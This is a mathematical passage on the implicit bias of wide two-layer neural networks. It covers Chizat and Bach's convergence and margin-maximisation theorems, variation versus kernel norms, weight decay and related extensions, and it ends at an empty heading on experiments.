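The network whose neurons all lie on the bisector falls short of the largest margin because no neuron starts in a better direction. A network with neurons in every direction avoids this problem, but it must be infinitely wide. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied such networks by tracking the distribution of the neurons instead of a list of weights. Finding the largest margin is then a convex problem. They proved that if gradient flow on the distribution converges, it ends at a global minimum of the training loss. The theorem does not cover unregularised classification, where the weights grow without bound, but it covers the same problem with weight decay.

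### A network as a distribution of neurons

Write $w = (a, b)$ for the weights of one neuron and $\phi(w, x) = b\max(0, a\cdot x)$ for its contribution to the output. Averaging the contributions of $k$ neurons instead of summing them gives

$$h(x) = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \phi(w_j, x) = \int \phi(w, x)\, d\mu(w),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that places a share $1/k$ on each neuron. The factor $1/k$ keeps the output finite as the width grows. The integral also makes sense when $\mu$ is a continuous density, which represents an infinitely wide network.

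The output is nonlinear in the weights but linear in $\mu$, because a half-and-half mixture of two distributions outputs the average of their outputs. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore also convex in $\mu$. The earlier example of two networks with swapped neurons no longer breaks convexity, because both networks correspond to the same distribution and mixing them changes nothing.

Homogeneity simplifies the description further. A neuron with direction $\eta = w/\|w\|$ contributes $\|w\|^2\phi(\eta, x)$, so only its direction and its squared length matter. Adding up the squared lengths by direction gives a measure on the unit sphere $\mathbb S$,

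$$\nu = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \|w_j\|^2\,\delta_{\eta_j},$$

where $\delta_\eta$ is one unit of mass at $\eta$. In a network of four neurons, one neuron of squared length 4 and three zero neurons give the same $\nu$ as four neurons of squared length 1 in the same direction. The total mass $\nu(\mathbb S)$ is $\|\theta\|^2/k$, so the factor $1/k$ cancels from the normalised margin:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i\int\phi(\eta, x_i)\,d\nu(\eta)}{\nu(\mathbb S)}.$$

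### The variation norm and the global maximum margin

The *variation norm* of a function $f$, written $\|f\|_{\mathcal F_1}$, is the smallest total mass $\nu(\mathbb S)$ with which neurons can represent it. The global maximum margin is the largest margin of any function whose variation norm is at most 1:

$$\gamma_1 = \max_{\nu \ge 0,\ \nu(\mathbb S) = 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\int\phi(\eta, x_i)\,d\nu(\eta).$$

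Each example's margin is linear in $\nu$, so the smallest margin over the examples, as a minimum of linear functions, is concave. The set of admissible $\nu$ is convex, so every local maximum is a global one.

A finite network can reach this maximum. The $n$ margins of $\nu$ form a point in $n$-dimensional space. This point is an average of the points for single directions. The best such average lies on the boundary of the set of all averages, because from an interior point one could raise every margin at once. By Carathéodory's theorem, a boundary point is an average of at most $n$ single-direction points, so $n$ neurons suffice. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that the largest reachable margin never falls as a network gets wider. For two layers, it therefore stops rising by width $n$, so any benefit of further width must come from training.

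The problem has a dual, which generalises the ceilings from the linear case. For shares $q_i \ge 0$ that sum to one, define the score of a direction as

$$s_q(\eta) = \sum_i q_i\, y_i\,\phi(\eta, x_i).$$

The $q$-weighted average of the margins equals $\int s_q\,d\nu$, so the highest score is a ceiling on the margin of every network. The minimax theorem shows that the lowest of these ceilings is exact:

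$$\gamma_1 = \min_q\ \max_{\eta\in\mathbb S}\ s_q(\eta).$$

A pair $(\nu, q)$ is optimal exactly when $\nu$ has mass only on directions with the highest score and $q$ has weight only on examples with the smallest margin. The bisector network is not optimal, because the directions along the two inputs score higher than the bisector. It still satisfies the KKT conditions, because they depend only on how a neuron compares with nearby directions.

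The problem can be hard to solve even though it is convex. Classical methods add one neuron at a time, in the direction with the highest score, and Chizat and Bach point out that finding this direction is NP-hard for homogeneous activations.

### Two normalisations and weight decay

Two versions of the variation norm are in use for ReLU networks. The one above uses the squared length of the whole neuron, $\|a\|^2 + b^2$, and an older one uses the mass from the two-input example, $|b|\,\|a\|$. The squared length is at least twice the mass, and multiplying $a$ by a suitable factor and dividing $b$ by it makes it exactly twice the mass without changing the neuron's output. The first norm is therefore exactly twice the second, and its margins are half as large. The same functions have the largest margin under both norms.

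The same rescaling explains the effect of *weight decay*, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss. Among all networks that compute a given function, the smallest penalty is proportional to the function's variation norm. Weight decay thus acts on the function as a penalty on the first power of each neuron's mass and, like an $\ell_1$ penalty, favours solutions with few distinct neurons.

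### Training only the output weights

A different norm appears if the input weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights train. Let the input directions $u$ be uniform on the unit sphere, with distribution $\tau$, and write

$$f(x) = \int \max(0, u\cdot x)\,g(u)\,d\tau(u).$$

The older variation norm is the smallest value of $\int|g|\,d\tau$ over all $g$ that represent $f$, including limits in which $g$ concentrates on single directions. The *kernel norm*, written $\|f\|_{\mathcal F_2}$, is the smallest value of $(\int g^2\,d\tau)^{1/2}$. When the input weights are fixed, the network is a linear classifier in its output weights. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the output weights then converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution for the Euclidean norm. As the width grows, this solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier for the kernel norm.

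The kernel norm is never smaller than the variation norm, and it can be far larger. To approximate a single neuron, $g$ must concentrate on a small cap of directions. If the cap covers a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sphere, a $g$ that is constant on the cap with $\int|g|\,d\tau = 1$ has kernel norm $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which goes to infinity as the cap shrinks. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, note that the kernel norm is infinite for any function not differentiable at least $d/2$ times. The kernel classifier therefore combines infinitely many neurons into a smooth function.

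In the two-input example, symmetry makes $g$ proportional to $\max(0, u\cdot x_1) + \max(0, u\cdot x_2)$. The margin per unit of mass is about 0.41, above the bisector's 0.342 but below the maximum of 0.5.

The gap matters more when most input coordinates are noise. Wei and colleagues built data whose first two coordinates, now written $x_1$ and $x_2$, are $(\pm1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, \pm1)$ for the other. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. Four neurons that compute $|x_1| - |x_2|$ have a margin of 0.25 per unit of mass in any dimension. Wei and colleagues proved that a kernel classifier of a related type, with features fixed by the random initialisation, needs on the order of $d$ times more examples than the regularised network.

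A kernel classifier can be trained by solving a finite convex program with one coefficient per training example, but Bach and Chizat know of no such program for the variation norm.

### Neurons in a shared potential

Gradient flow on the weights can also be described as a motion of the distribution $\mu$. With the exponential loss, and with time sped up by a factor $k$ to offset the $1/k$ in the output, each neuron moves according to

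$$\dot w_j = \nabla P_t(w_j), \qquad P_t(w) = \sum_i e^{-m_i}\, y_i\,\phi(w, x_i).$$

All neurons climb the same function $P_t$, called the potential, and affect each other only through the margins $m_i$. On the unit sphere, $P_t$ is the training loss $R$ times the score $s_q$, where $q$ now stands for the dual variables at time $t$. Neurons thus move towards directions with higher scores, and the scores change with the margins.

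As the width goes to infinity, the distribution of neurons follows a *Wasserstein gradient flow*. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) describes the flow as the limit of small steps, each of which minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared Wasserstein distance from the previous distribution. Chizat and Bach proved that if the initial weights of ever wider networks approach a distribution $\mu_0$, their training paths approach the unique flow that starts at $\mu_0$. The approximation holds over any fixed time span, but the known bounds on the required width grow exponentially with that span.

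Seen on the sphere, the flow does two things at once. Write $w = r\eta$, with $r$ the length of the neuron. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,r^2 = 4\,P_t(\eta)\,r^2, \qquad \dot\eta = \nabla_{\mathbb S}P_t(\eta),$$

where $\nabla_{\mathbb S}$ is the gradient along the sphere. Mass moves uphill, and along the way it multiplies at a rate proportional to the potential. The speed at which a neuron turns doesn't depend on its length. In the two-input example with equal shares, a neuron along $x_1$ with balanced layers gains mass at the relative rate $R$, and one on the bisector at only $0.68R$. Even a tiny initial mass along the inputs therefore grows faster than the mass on the bisector. Multiplication can't create mass where there was none, however, so the initial distribution matters.

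### Chizat and Bach's theorem of 2018

The theorem covers losses that are convex in the output, with or without a penalty such as weight decay. It requires $\phi$ to be differentiable and homogeneous of degree 2. The initial distribution must also include neurons in every direction, in the sense that every path from a small sphere around the origin to a larger one passes through its support. A distribution that covers a whole sphere satisfies this condition, but no finite set of neurons does. Under these assumptions, if the flow converges in Wasserstein distance, its limit is a global minimum. A companion theorem covers bounded activations such as the sigmoid, with a different condition on the initial weights.

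For smooth $\phi$, Bach and Chizat give a short proof that follows the mass on the sphere. Let $G$ be the limiting potential, minus $\lambda$ if there is weight decay.

1. At every finite time, the flow has moved the directions by a smooth invertible map and multiplied their masses by positive factors. A distribution that starts with full support therefore keeps it.
2. In the limit, the mass no longer changes, so $G = 0$ wherever the limit has mass. A global minimum also requires $G \le 0$ in every other direction. Because the problem is convex, these two conditions are sufficient.
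3. Suppose $G$ is positive somewhere. Choose a level $v > 0$ below its maximum such that the slope of $G$ vanishes nowhere on the level set $G = v$. Sard's theorem guarantees that such a level exists if $\phi$ is smooth enough.
4. Let $K$ be the region where $G \ge v$. On its boundary, the uphill motion points inwards. Late in training the actual potential is close to $G$, so no mass leaves $K$ and the mass inside multiplies at a rate of at least $2v$.
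5. By step 1, there is some mass in $K$. It grows exponentially, which contradicts convergence.

The argument uses homogeneity of degree 2 in the multiplication of mass, and it uses full support in step 5. The bisector network satisfies step 2 only where it has neurons.

The differentiability condition excludes ReLU, so Chizat and Bach train different parameters for the same class of functions. They fix each neuron's output weight at $+1$ or $-1$ and replace each input weight $a_i$ by $a_i|a_i|$, which makes $\phi$ differentiable. Peyré reports that later work handled ordinary ReLU networks whose initial distribution has a density.

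The assumption of convergence is harder to remove. Chizat and Bach did not expect a flow to stay bounded without converging, but they could not rule it out. For the squared loss, convergence was still an open problem in 2026, even for flows that start near a minimum. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) then gave the first proof of local convergence for infinitely wide ReLU networks whose target is a continuous density of neurons. It shows that the error falls at a polynomial rate if the inputs are uniform on a sphere, the target is an even function, all output weights are positive and the initial error is small. The paper's simulations with 800 neurons and two-dimensional inputs also converged from starting points that the proof does not cover.

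The theorem gives no width at which a finite network comes close to the minimum, but modest widths were enough in experiments. When Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks to reproduce a network with four neurons, a network of five neurons failed, while networks of 10 and 100 succeeded. Bach and Chizat repeated the test with 100 input dimensions and a target network of ten neurons, and the success rate over 30 runs rose quickly towards one as the width passed ten. These tasks all used small target networks, the squared loss and fresh data.

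### Why the theorem does not settle the margin

On data that the network can classify correctly, the weights grow without bound under the unregularised exponential or logistic loss, so the flow has no limit in Wasserstein distance. The theorem assumes that this limit exists, so it does not apply to exactly the data for which the margin question arises. Even a version that allowed divergence would prove only that the loss goes to zero, which does not determine the direction of the weights.

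One way to handle the unbounded mass is to follow the normalised distribution $\nu/\nu(\mathbb S)$, as Chizat and Bach did in their 2020 theorem. The other is to add weight decay, which keeps the mass finite, and then make the decay small.

### The margin under vanishing weight decay

Wei and colleagues took the second approach. They added a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^r$, for any fixed $r > 0$, to the average logistic loss. They proved that as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser tends to the largest margin the architecture can achieve at its width. The theorem holds for every homogeneous architecture that can separate the data, at any depth and width.

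Comparing two networks of equal norm shows why. Let the minimiser have norm $\rho$ and normalised margin $\gamma_\lambda$, and let $\gamma^*$ be the largest margin. Rescale a network with margin $\gamma^*$ to norm $\rho$. Both networks pay the same penalty, so the minimiser must have the lower training loss. Its loss is at least the contribution of its worst example, and the competitor's loss is at most that of an example with margin $\rho^L\gamma^*$. Once all of the minimiser's margins are positive,

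$$\frac{1}{2n}\,e^{-\rho^L\gamma_\lambda} \;\le\; e^{-\rho^L\gamma^*}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma_\lambda \;\ge\; \gamma^* - \frac{\log(2n)}{\rho^L}.$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $\rho$ goes to infinity and the gap closes.

The result concerns the global minimiser, which gradient flow must still find. The 2018 theorem applies to infinitely wide two-layer networks with weight decay because the regularised loss has a finite minimiser. If the flow converges for each $\lambda$, its limits approach the global maximum margin as $\lambda$ goes to zero. But the flow must reach its limit before $\lambda$ shrinks, and weight decay changes the training objective, so this doesn't establish an implicit bias.

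Weight decay can also matter in practice. Wei and colleagues trained two-layer networks for 20,000 steps from large random weights, on 200 examples labelled by a ten-neuron network. Training error reached zero within 50 steps, but networks with weight decay later reached a larger margin and better test accuracy than networks without it. In the unregularised networks, few neurons switched between active and inactive on any training example, a sign that these networks behaved much like kernel classifiers. The experiment does not refute the theory of unregularised flow, which concerns infinite time, but it shows that training from large initial weights can take a long time to approach the limit.

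### Adding noise

Wei and colleagues proved convergence, instead of assuming it, by adding noise to the Wasserstein gradient flow. Their modified flow continually removes a small fraction $\sigma$ of the neurons and replaces them with new ones in uniformly random directions, so every direction always has some mass. They proved that this flow comes within $\varepsilon$ of the regularised minimum in time proportional to $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, up to factors polynomial in the other quantities. The proof assumes that $\phi$ is differentiable and that the flow exists.

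The bound applies only to infinitely wide networks and is hard to transfer to finite ones, because the proof sets $\sigma$ exponentially small in the dimension $d$. A finite network would need exponentially many neurons for the procedure to replace even one of them in the allotted time.

*Mean-field Langevin dynamics* instead adds Gaussian noise to the motion of every neuron. Peyré reviews the classical result that such diffusion is the Wasserstein gradient flow of the distribution's negative entropy. The noisy flow therefore minimises the regularised loss plus a temperature times the negative entropy. Under a log-Sobolev inequality, the gap between this objective and its minimum shrinks at a rate at least proportional to its size, so convergence is exponential.

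*Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (Chen, Nitanda and colleagues, 2025) traces how these guarantees developed. Work from 2022 proved exponential convergence at infinite width. Papers from 2023 and 2024 added bounds for finitely many neurons and finite steps, and work in 2024 and 2025 reduced the number of neurons needed. The 2025 paper also extends the method to a pair of nested training problems whose outer objective is not convex.

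These guarantees come with a smaller margin. A distribution on $n$ neurons can reach the global maximum margin, but negative entropy is infinite for any distribution concentrated on finitely many neurons, so at any positive temperature the noisy flow ends at a smoothed-out solution. Lowering the temperature brings this solution closer to the margin maximiser, but in the standard bounds the convergence rate shrinks exponentially in the inverse temperature.

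### Activations that are not homogeneous

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, May 2026) extends the 2018 theorem to smooth activations common in language models, such as GELU and SiLU, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. These models are not exactly homogeneous, so step 4 of the proof above needs a replacement. The replacement is to find an *escape region*, a set of weights. As long as the distribution stays close to a non-optimal limit, neurons that start in this region keep a potential above some positive constant, so the squared length of their output weights grows at least linearly in time. With full support, some neurons always start there, so the average squared weight grows without bound, which rules out convergence to that limit.

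They construct such regions in three ways. The first covers bounded activations with a single output, and its proof corrects an argument from 2018. The second handles activations that look like ReLU at large weights, but its application to two-layer networks assumes that the inputs have a continuous density, so it doesn't directly cover a finite training set. The third allows finite data if a certain function of the weights has a well-behaved local maximum, which is hard to check in advance.

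The extended theorem still assumes that the flow converges in Wasserstein distance, and it covers only the loss without a penalty. Like the 2018 theorem, it therefore does not determine the direction of the weights on separable data with the logistic loss.

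## The 2020 theorem on global margin maximisation

On data that a network can classify correctly, the total mass of its neurons grows without bound, so there is no limit for the 2018 theorem to describe. Chizat and Bach's 2020 theorem instead concerns the share of the mass in each direction. It states that if these shares and the dual variables converge, an infinitely wide two-layer network reaches the global maximum margin in the limit. Lyu and Li had shown that gradient flow reaches a KKT point of a non-convex problem. Under the 2020 theorem's conditions, the limit solves a convex problem and is therefore a global optimum.

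### The statement and its conditions

As before, $\nu_t$ is the measure on the unit sphere $\mathbb S$ that records how much mass the network has in each direction at time $t$, and $\bar\nu_t = \nu_t/\nu_t(\mathbb S)$ is its normalised version, with total mass 1. The theorem concludes that the limit $\bar\nu_\infty$ reaches the largest possible margin:

$$\min_i\ y_i\int\phi(\eta, x_i)\,d\bar\nu_\infty(\eta) = \gamma_1.$$

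It has the following conditions.

- The contribution $\phi(w,x)$ of a neuron is homogeneous of degree 2 in its weights. The mass in a direction then grows at a rate that depends only on the score of that direction, and the optimality conditions of the margin problem involve the same score.
- The neurons are balanced, meaning that for every direction some other direction gives the opposite output on every input. Reversing the sign of $b$ does this for a ReLU neuron. Balance ensures that the highest score is positive unless all scores are zero.
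- The functions $\phi(\cdot, x_1), \dots, \phi(\cdot, x_n)$ are linearly independent. Equivalently, networks of this kind can fit any labels on the training inputs, which ReLU and squared ReLU networks can do whenever the inputs are distinct. This condition prevents the scores from being zero in every direction.
- The contribution $\phi$ is differentiable in the weights, and its gradient is Lipschitz, so it has no jumps. The slopes of the scores then converge whenever the dual variables do.
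- The contribution $\phi$ is subanalytic, a condition that excludes wild oscillation, much as definability does in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. Piecewise polynomials satisfy it.
- The loss has an exponential tail, decreases strictly as the margin grows, and has a slope bounded away from zero on misclassified examples. It need not be convex. The exponential tail makes the dual variables concentrate on the examples with the smallest margin.
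- The initial distribution has full support, with some mass near every direction. Gaussian initial weights satisfy this condition.
- The dual variables $q_i(t)$ converge as $t$ goes to infinity.
- The normalised distribution $\bar\nu_t$ converges weakly, which means that the $\bar\nu_t$-average of every continuous function on the sphere converges.

One can check the first seven conditions before training begins. The last two concern the whole course of training, and Chizat and Bach left open whether they hold.

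A ReLU network meets every condition on $\phi$ except differentiability. A squared ReLU network meets them all if only the input weights are trained and each output weight stays at $+1$ or $-1$, so that $\phi(w,x) = \pm\max(0, a\cdot x)^2$. If the output weights were also trained, $\phi$ would have degree 3 instead of 2.

The degree of $\phi$ matters because it determines how a neuron's growth rate depends on its length. Suppose $\phi$ had degree $p$, and a neuron of length $r$ pointed in a direction with score $s$. Its length would grow at the relative rate $p\,r^{p-2}s$. At $p = 2$ this rate doesn't depend on length, so a short neuron in a high-scoring direction eventually outgrows a long one in a low-scoring direction. At $p = 3$ the rate increases with length, so a long neuron in a low-scoring direction can remain longer permanently.

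### The proof

Chizat and Bach study the gradient flow of $\log(1/R)$ instead of the flow of the loss $R$ itself. The gradient of $\log(1/R)$ is $-\nabla R/R$, so the two flows follow the same path at different speeds. For the rest of the proof, $t$ is time on this logarithmic clock. A neuron $w = r\eta$ then obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,r^2 = 4\,s_t(\eta)\,r^2, \qquad \dot\eta = \nabla_{\mathbb S}\,s_t(\eta), \qquad s_t(\eta) = \sum_i q_i(t)\,y_i\,\phi(\eta, x_i).$$

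These are the equations of the previous section without the factor $R$.

At any time, the score function is a linear combination of $n$ fixed functions whose coefficients are the dual variables. If the dual variables converge, the score function converges uniformly over the sphere to a limit $s_\infty$, and its slopes converge uniformly to those of $s_\infty$. For the exponential loss, the dual variables always sum to one, so their limits cannot all be zero. Since the $n$ functions are linearly independent, $s_\infty$ is not zero everywhere, and balance then implies that its maximum $M$ is positive.

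The next step reuses the trap from the 2018 proof. Sard's theorem for subanalytic functions gives a small $v > 0$ for which the slope of $s_\infty$ vanishes nowhere on the boundary of the set $K$ of directions with $s_\infty \ge M - v$. From some time $t_0$ on, the actual scores lie within $v$ of their limits and no mass leaves $K$, so the mass inside multiplies at a rate of at least $4(M - 2v)$:

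$$\nu_t(K) \;\ge\; e^{4(M-2v)(t - t_0)}\,\nu_{t_0}(K).$$

Full support guarantees that $\nu_{t_0}(K)$ is positive, so the total mass goes to infinity. Such growth contradicted convergence in the 2018 proof, but it is allowed here because only the normalised distribution has to converge.

The loss also goes to zero. Along the flow, $\log(1/R)$ rises at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the neurons. The radial motion of the neurons in $K$ alone contributes at least $4(M-2v)^2\,\nu_t(K)$, which grows without bound. All margins therefore go to infinity. Write $\bar m_i$ for the margin of example $i$ under the normalised distribution $\bar\nu_t$, so that the actual margin is $\nu_t(\mathbb S)\,\bar m_i$. For the exponential loss,

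$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = e^{-\nu_t(\mathbb S)\,(\bar m_i - \bar m_j)}.$$

Since the total mass diverges, any example whose normalised margin stays above the smallest one loses all its dual weight.

Directions with lower scores lose their share of the mass in the same way. Late in training, the directions with $s_\infty < M - 4v$ have actual scores below $M - 3v$. The uphill motion brings no new mass into this set, so its mass grows at a rate of at most $4(M - 3v)$. The mass in $K$ grows at a rate of at least $4(M - 2v)$, so the ratio of the first mass to the second falls at least as fast as $e^{-4vt}$. Because $v$ can be arbitrarily small, the limit $\bar\nu_\infty$ has mass only where $s_\infty = M$.

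These facts give the result in one line. Let $q$ now stand for the limiting dual variables and $\bar m_i$ for the margins under $\bar\nu_\infty$. Then

$$\min_i \bar m_i \;=\; \sum_i q_i\,\bar m_i \;=\; \int s_\infty\,d\bar\nu_\infty \;=\; M.$$

The first equality holds because $q$ has weight only on the examples with the smallest margin, the second is the definition of the score, and the third holds because $\bar\nu_\infty$ has mass only on the best directions. As the previous section showed, for any choice of dual variables, the highest score is an upper bound on the margin of every network. The limit attains the bound $M$, so no network has a larger margin, and $M = \gamma_1$. The total mass therefore grows like $e^{4\gamma_1 t}$ on the logarithmic clock, up to lower-order factors.

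Of the two convergence assumptions, the proof needs only convergence of the dual variables to show that the normalised margin converges to the global maximum. The argument about the scores uses only this assumption. If the normalised distribution $\bar\nu_t$ failed to converge, one could still pick a sequence of times along which it does, because the distributions on a sphere form a compact set. The rest of the proof applies to every such sequence, so every limit point of $\bar\nu_t$ has margin $\gamma_1$. The proof has no similar substitute for dual convergence. If the dual variables kept moving, the best directions would move with them, and no fixed region would trap mass.

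### Growth rates in the two-input example

The example with two inputs 140 degrees apart shows the mechanism with explicit numbers. The neurons are ReLUs with $\|a\| = |b|$, their input directions are spread evenly around the circle, and the output weights are positive for half of the neurons in each direction and negative for the rest. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, but one can solve the flow by hand here.

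The initial distribution is symmetric about the bisector of the two inputs, and the flow preserves this symmetry. Both margins are therefore always equal, and the dual variables are 1/2 and 1/2 at all times. Dual convergence holds trivially, and every neuron climbs a landscape that never changes. The rate at which a neuron gains mass is four times the score of its direction:

| Direction of the neuron | Score | Mass after time $t$, relative to the start |
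|---|---|---|
| Along one input, positive output weight | 0.25 | $e^{t}$ |
| On the bisector, positive output weight | 0.171 | $e^{0.684\,t}$ |
| Inactive on both inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Along one input, negative output weight | −0.25 | $e^{-t}$ |

If a neuron along an input and a neuron on the bisector start with equal mass, the first has about 5 times the mass of the second at $t = 5$, 24 times at $t = 10$ and 550 times at $t = 20$.

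This can happen without any neurons leaving the bisector. Of the neurons with positive output weights, the 11% that start within 20 degrees of the bisector turn towards it, 39% turn towards each of the two inputs, and the remaining 11% are inactive on both. A neuron that starts at an angle $\delta$ from its destination ends up with $\cos^4(\delta/2)$ times the mass it would have had starting there. Summed over all starting directions, the mass on the two inputs together is eventually about $5.4\,e^{0.316\,t}$ times the mass on the bisector, or 3,000 times at $t = 20$. The mass on the bisector still grows without bound, but its share goes to zero, and the normalised margin tends to 0.25, the global maximum.

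If all neurons start on the bisector, the dual variables are also 1/2 and 1/2 throughout, and the normalised distribution doesn't change. Both convergence conditions hold, yet the margin stays at 0.171. This network meets all of the theorem's conditions on the training run except full support.

The rates look fast because they are measured in logarithmic time. In the ordinary time $t$ of gradient flow on the loss, one unit of logarithmic time takes about $1/R$ units, and $R$ shrinks exponentially in the total mass. The total mass therefore grows like $4\log t$ and the mass on the bisector like its 0.684th power, so the bisector's share of the mass falls like $(\log t)^{-0.316}$. To halve that share, $\log t$ has to grow about ninefold, for instance from $t = 10^3$ to $t = 10^{27}$. Training schedules that enlarge the steps as the loss falls, as Lyu and Li's did, stay closer to logarithmic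 time.

### Finite networks

A network of finite width $k$ starts from $k$ random neurons, and the 2018 approximation result guarantees that it stays close to the infinite-width flow only over a fixed time span. The theorem concerns infinite time, so a finite network could in principle follow the infinite-width flow for a while and then converge to a KKT point with a poor margin.

Chizat and Bach rule this out in a corollary. Suppose the theorem's conditions hold for the infinite-width flow and the initial neurons of the finite networks approach its initial distribution as $k$ grows. The normalised margin then tends to $\gamma_1$ as width and time go to infinity, whichever of the two limits comes first. The argument uses the fact that the smoothed margin can hardly fall:

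1. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, choose a time $t_0$ at which the infinite network has a margin within $\varepsilon/3$ of $\gamma_1$ and a very large total mass.
2. Choose a width $k_0$ such that every network at least this wide still follows the infinite one closely at $t_0$.
3. After $t_0$ the smoothed margin cannot fall by more than $n$ divided by the total mass at $t_0$, which is below $\varepsilon/3$ if $t_0$ is late enough.
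4. The normalised margin stays close to the smoothed one once the mass is large, so it remains within about $\varepsilon$ of $\gamma_1$ for ever.

Only the infinite-width flow has to satisfy the convergence conditions. The result carries over to the finite networks even if we don't know how their own dual variables behave.

The corollary gives no value for $k_0$. The proof needs a width that suffices up to time $t_0$, and the theorem does not bound $t_0$ because it assumes convergence without a rate. In their 2021 review, Bach and Chizat still listed the number of neurons and the convergence time as open problems. The 2020 paper does give a convergence rate for a simplified model in which each neuron keeps its initial direction and only its length changes.

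### The version for ReLU

The contribution $b\max(0, a\cdot x)$ of a ReLU neuron is not differentiable in two situations. When $a = 0$, the kink affects every input. When $a\cdot x = 0$ for some training input $x$, the gradient jumps as $a$ crosses that boundary. A second theorem by Chizat and Bach handles each problem with a separate assumption.

To avoid the first problem, the theorem assumes that every neuron starts with $\|a\| = |b|$. Gradient flow keeps $\|a\|^2 - b^2$ constant, so the two norms stay equal and $a$ can reach zero only if the whole neuron does. To avoid the second, the theorem replaces the finite training set with a distribution of inputs that has a bounded density on a bounded region. Each boundary $a\cdot x = 0$ then has probability zero, and averaging over the inputs smooths out the jump in the gradient. The labels must be a continuous function of the input, so there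 is a gap between the two classes.

The theorem keeps the two convergence assumptions but replaces the dual variables with a distribution over inputs. It adds a third assumption, that the scores converge together with their slopes and that the limiting score has the property Sard's theorem guarantees for smoother functions. The limit then again has the largest margin, now over all inputs in the region. The proof shows that a gradient flow with this starting point exists, but not that it is unique.

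Chizat and Bach call the added assumption arguably too strong and state the theorem mainly to point to the open questions. The values of the scores converge automatically, but their slopes may not. The assumption requires the limiting score to have a continuous slope, which fails if the limiting dual distribution sits on a finite number of inputs. This may well happen, because the dual weight moves to the inputs with the smallest margin, and there may be only a few of them. It happens in the two-input example, where the score has a kink 20 degrees from the bisector on either side, at the angle where a neuron stops being active on one of the inputs. The flow in that example still reaches the global maximum, so the proof needs the assumption but the conclusion can hold without it.

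So neither theorem applies to the most common case, a ReLU network with a finite training set. For such a network, the result remains a well-supported conjecture, even if we assume dual convergence.

### Weighted losses

Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, extended the theorem to a loss that gives each training example its own weight. Outcome weighted learning uses data from a randomised trial to find a rule that assigns treatments to patients. It trains a classifier to predict which of two treatments each patient received, and multiplies each patient's loss by the observed outcome divided by the probability of that treatment. Patients who did well therefore have more influence on the rule.

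For the logistic and exponential losses, Wang concludes that as width and time go to infinity, the network tends to a classifier that separates the data with the smallest variation norm. The result still assumes that the predictions converge up to normalisation, which is the central condition of the 2020 theorem.

The outcome weights do not affect the limiting problem. Multiplying an exponential loss by a weight $c > 0$ gives $c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log c)}$, which subtracts the constant $\log c$ from the margin. A weight of 10 shifts the margin by 2.3, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. This is a drawback for treatment rules because, in the limit, the classifier reproduces the treatment each patient received, whether the patient did well or badly, as long as the weight is positive. Wang's practical methods avoid the limit by adding a penalty and, in one simulation, by using each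 example only once.

### What the largest margin implies for new data

Chizat and Bach also asked whether the maximum-margin classifier for the variation norm predicts well on new inputs. Their bound on its error depends on how far apart the two classes are after a projection onto a few dimensions. Define the gap between the classes as the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels, and let $\Delta_r$ be the largest gap possible after projecting the inputs onto an $r$-dimensional subspace. If $\Delta_r$ is nearly as large as the gap in the full space for some small $r$, the problem has a hidden low-dimensional structure.

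Suppose that all inputs have length at most $R$ (in this subsection a length, not the loss) and that every training set drawn from the data distribution has a gap of at least $\Delta_r$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of $n$ examples, the test error of the maximum-margin classifier is at most

$$\frac{C_\varepsilon(r)}{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac{R}{\Delta_r}\Big)^{\frac{r+3}{2-\varepsilon}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log B}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

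Here $\varepsilon$ is any number between 0 and 1, and the constant $C_\varepsilon(r)$ depends on $r$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on the input dimension $d$. $B$ grows only logarithmically with $R/\Delta_r$. The bound also requires $\Delta_r$ to be below a constant that depends on $r$.

The proof first bounds the largest margin $\gamma_1$ from below. On the $r$-dimensional projection, some function with slope at most $4/\Delta_r$ equals 2 at the positive training inputs and $-2$ at the negative ones. A function of finite kernel norm $N$ on the $r$-dimensional space approximates it to within 1, and so has a margin of at least 1. Composing this approximation with the projection gives a function on the full space whose variation norm is at most $N$, so $\gamma_1 \ge 1/N$. The norm $N$ depends on $r$ but not on $d$, and it produces the power of $R/\Delta_r$ in the bound. A classical result then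 bounds the test error by roughly $4/(\gamma_1\sqrt n)$ plus smaller terms.

The maximum-margin classifier for the kernel norm satisfies the same bound only with $r = d$, because the step from the projection to the full space fails for this norm. The exponent then grows with the input dimension. Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that the kernel classifier does worse, but Wei and colleagues give an example in which a kernel classifier does need on the order of $d$ times more data.

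The bound shows how the error scales, but its values are too large to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. For the 15-dimensional data in the experiments below, $R = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$ and the gap in a two-dimensional projection is $\Delta_2 = 1/8$, so $R/\Delta_2$ is about 31. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the exponent is about 2.5, and raising the ratio to that power gives about 5,300. Even with a constant of 1, the bound on the error therefore drops below 100% only after about 28 million examples. For the kernel classifier, the exponent is about 9 and the number of examples needed is more than $10^{26}$. Chizat and Bach also note that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is not the best possible, since the test error can fall exponentially in $n$ when there is a gap between the classes.

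### Experiments with wide ReLU networks

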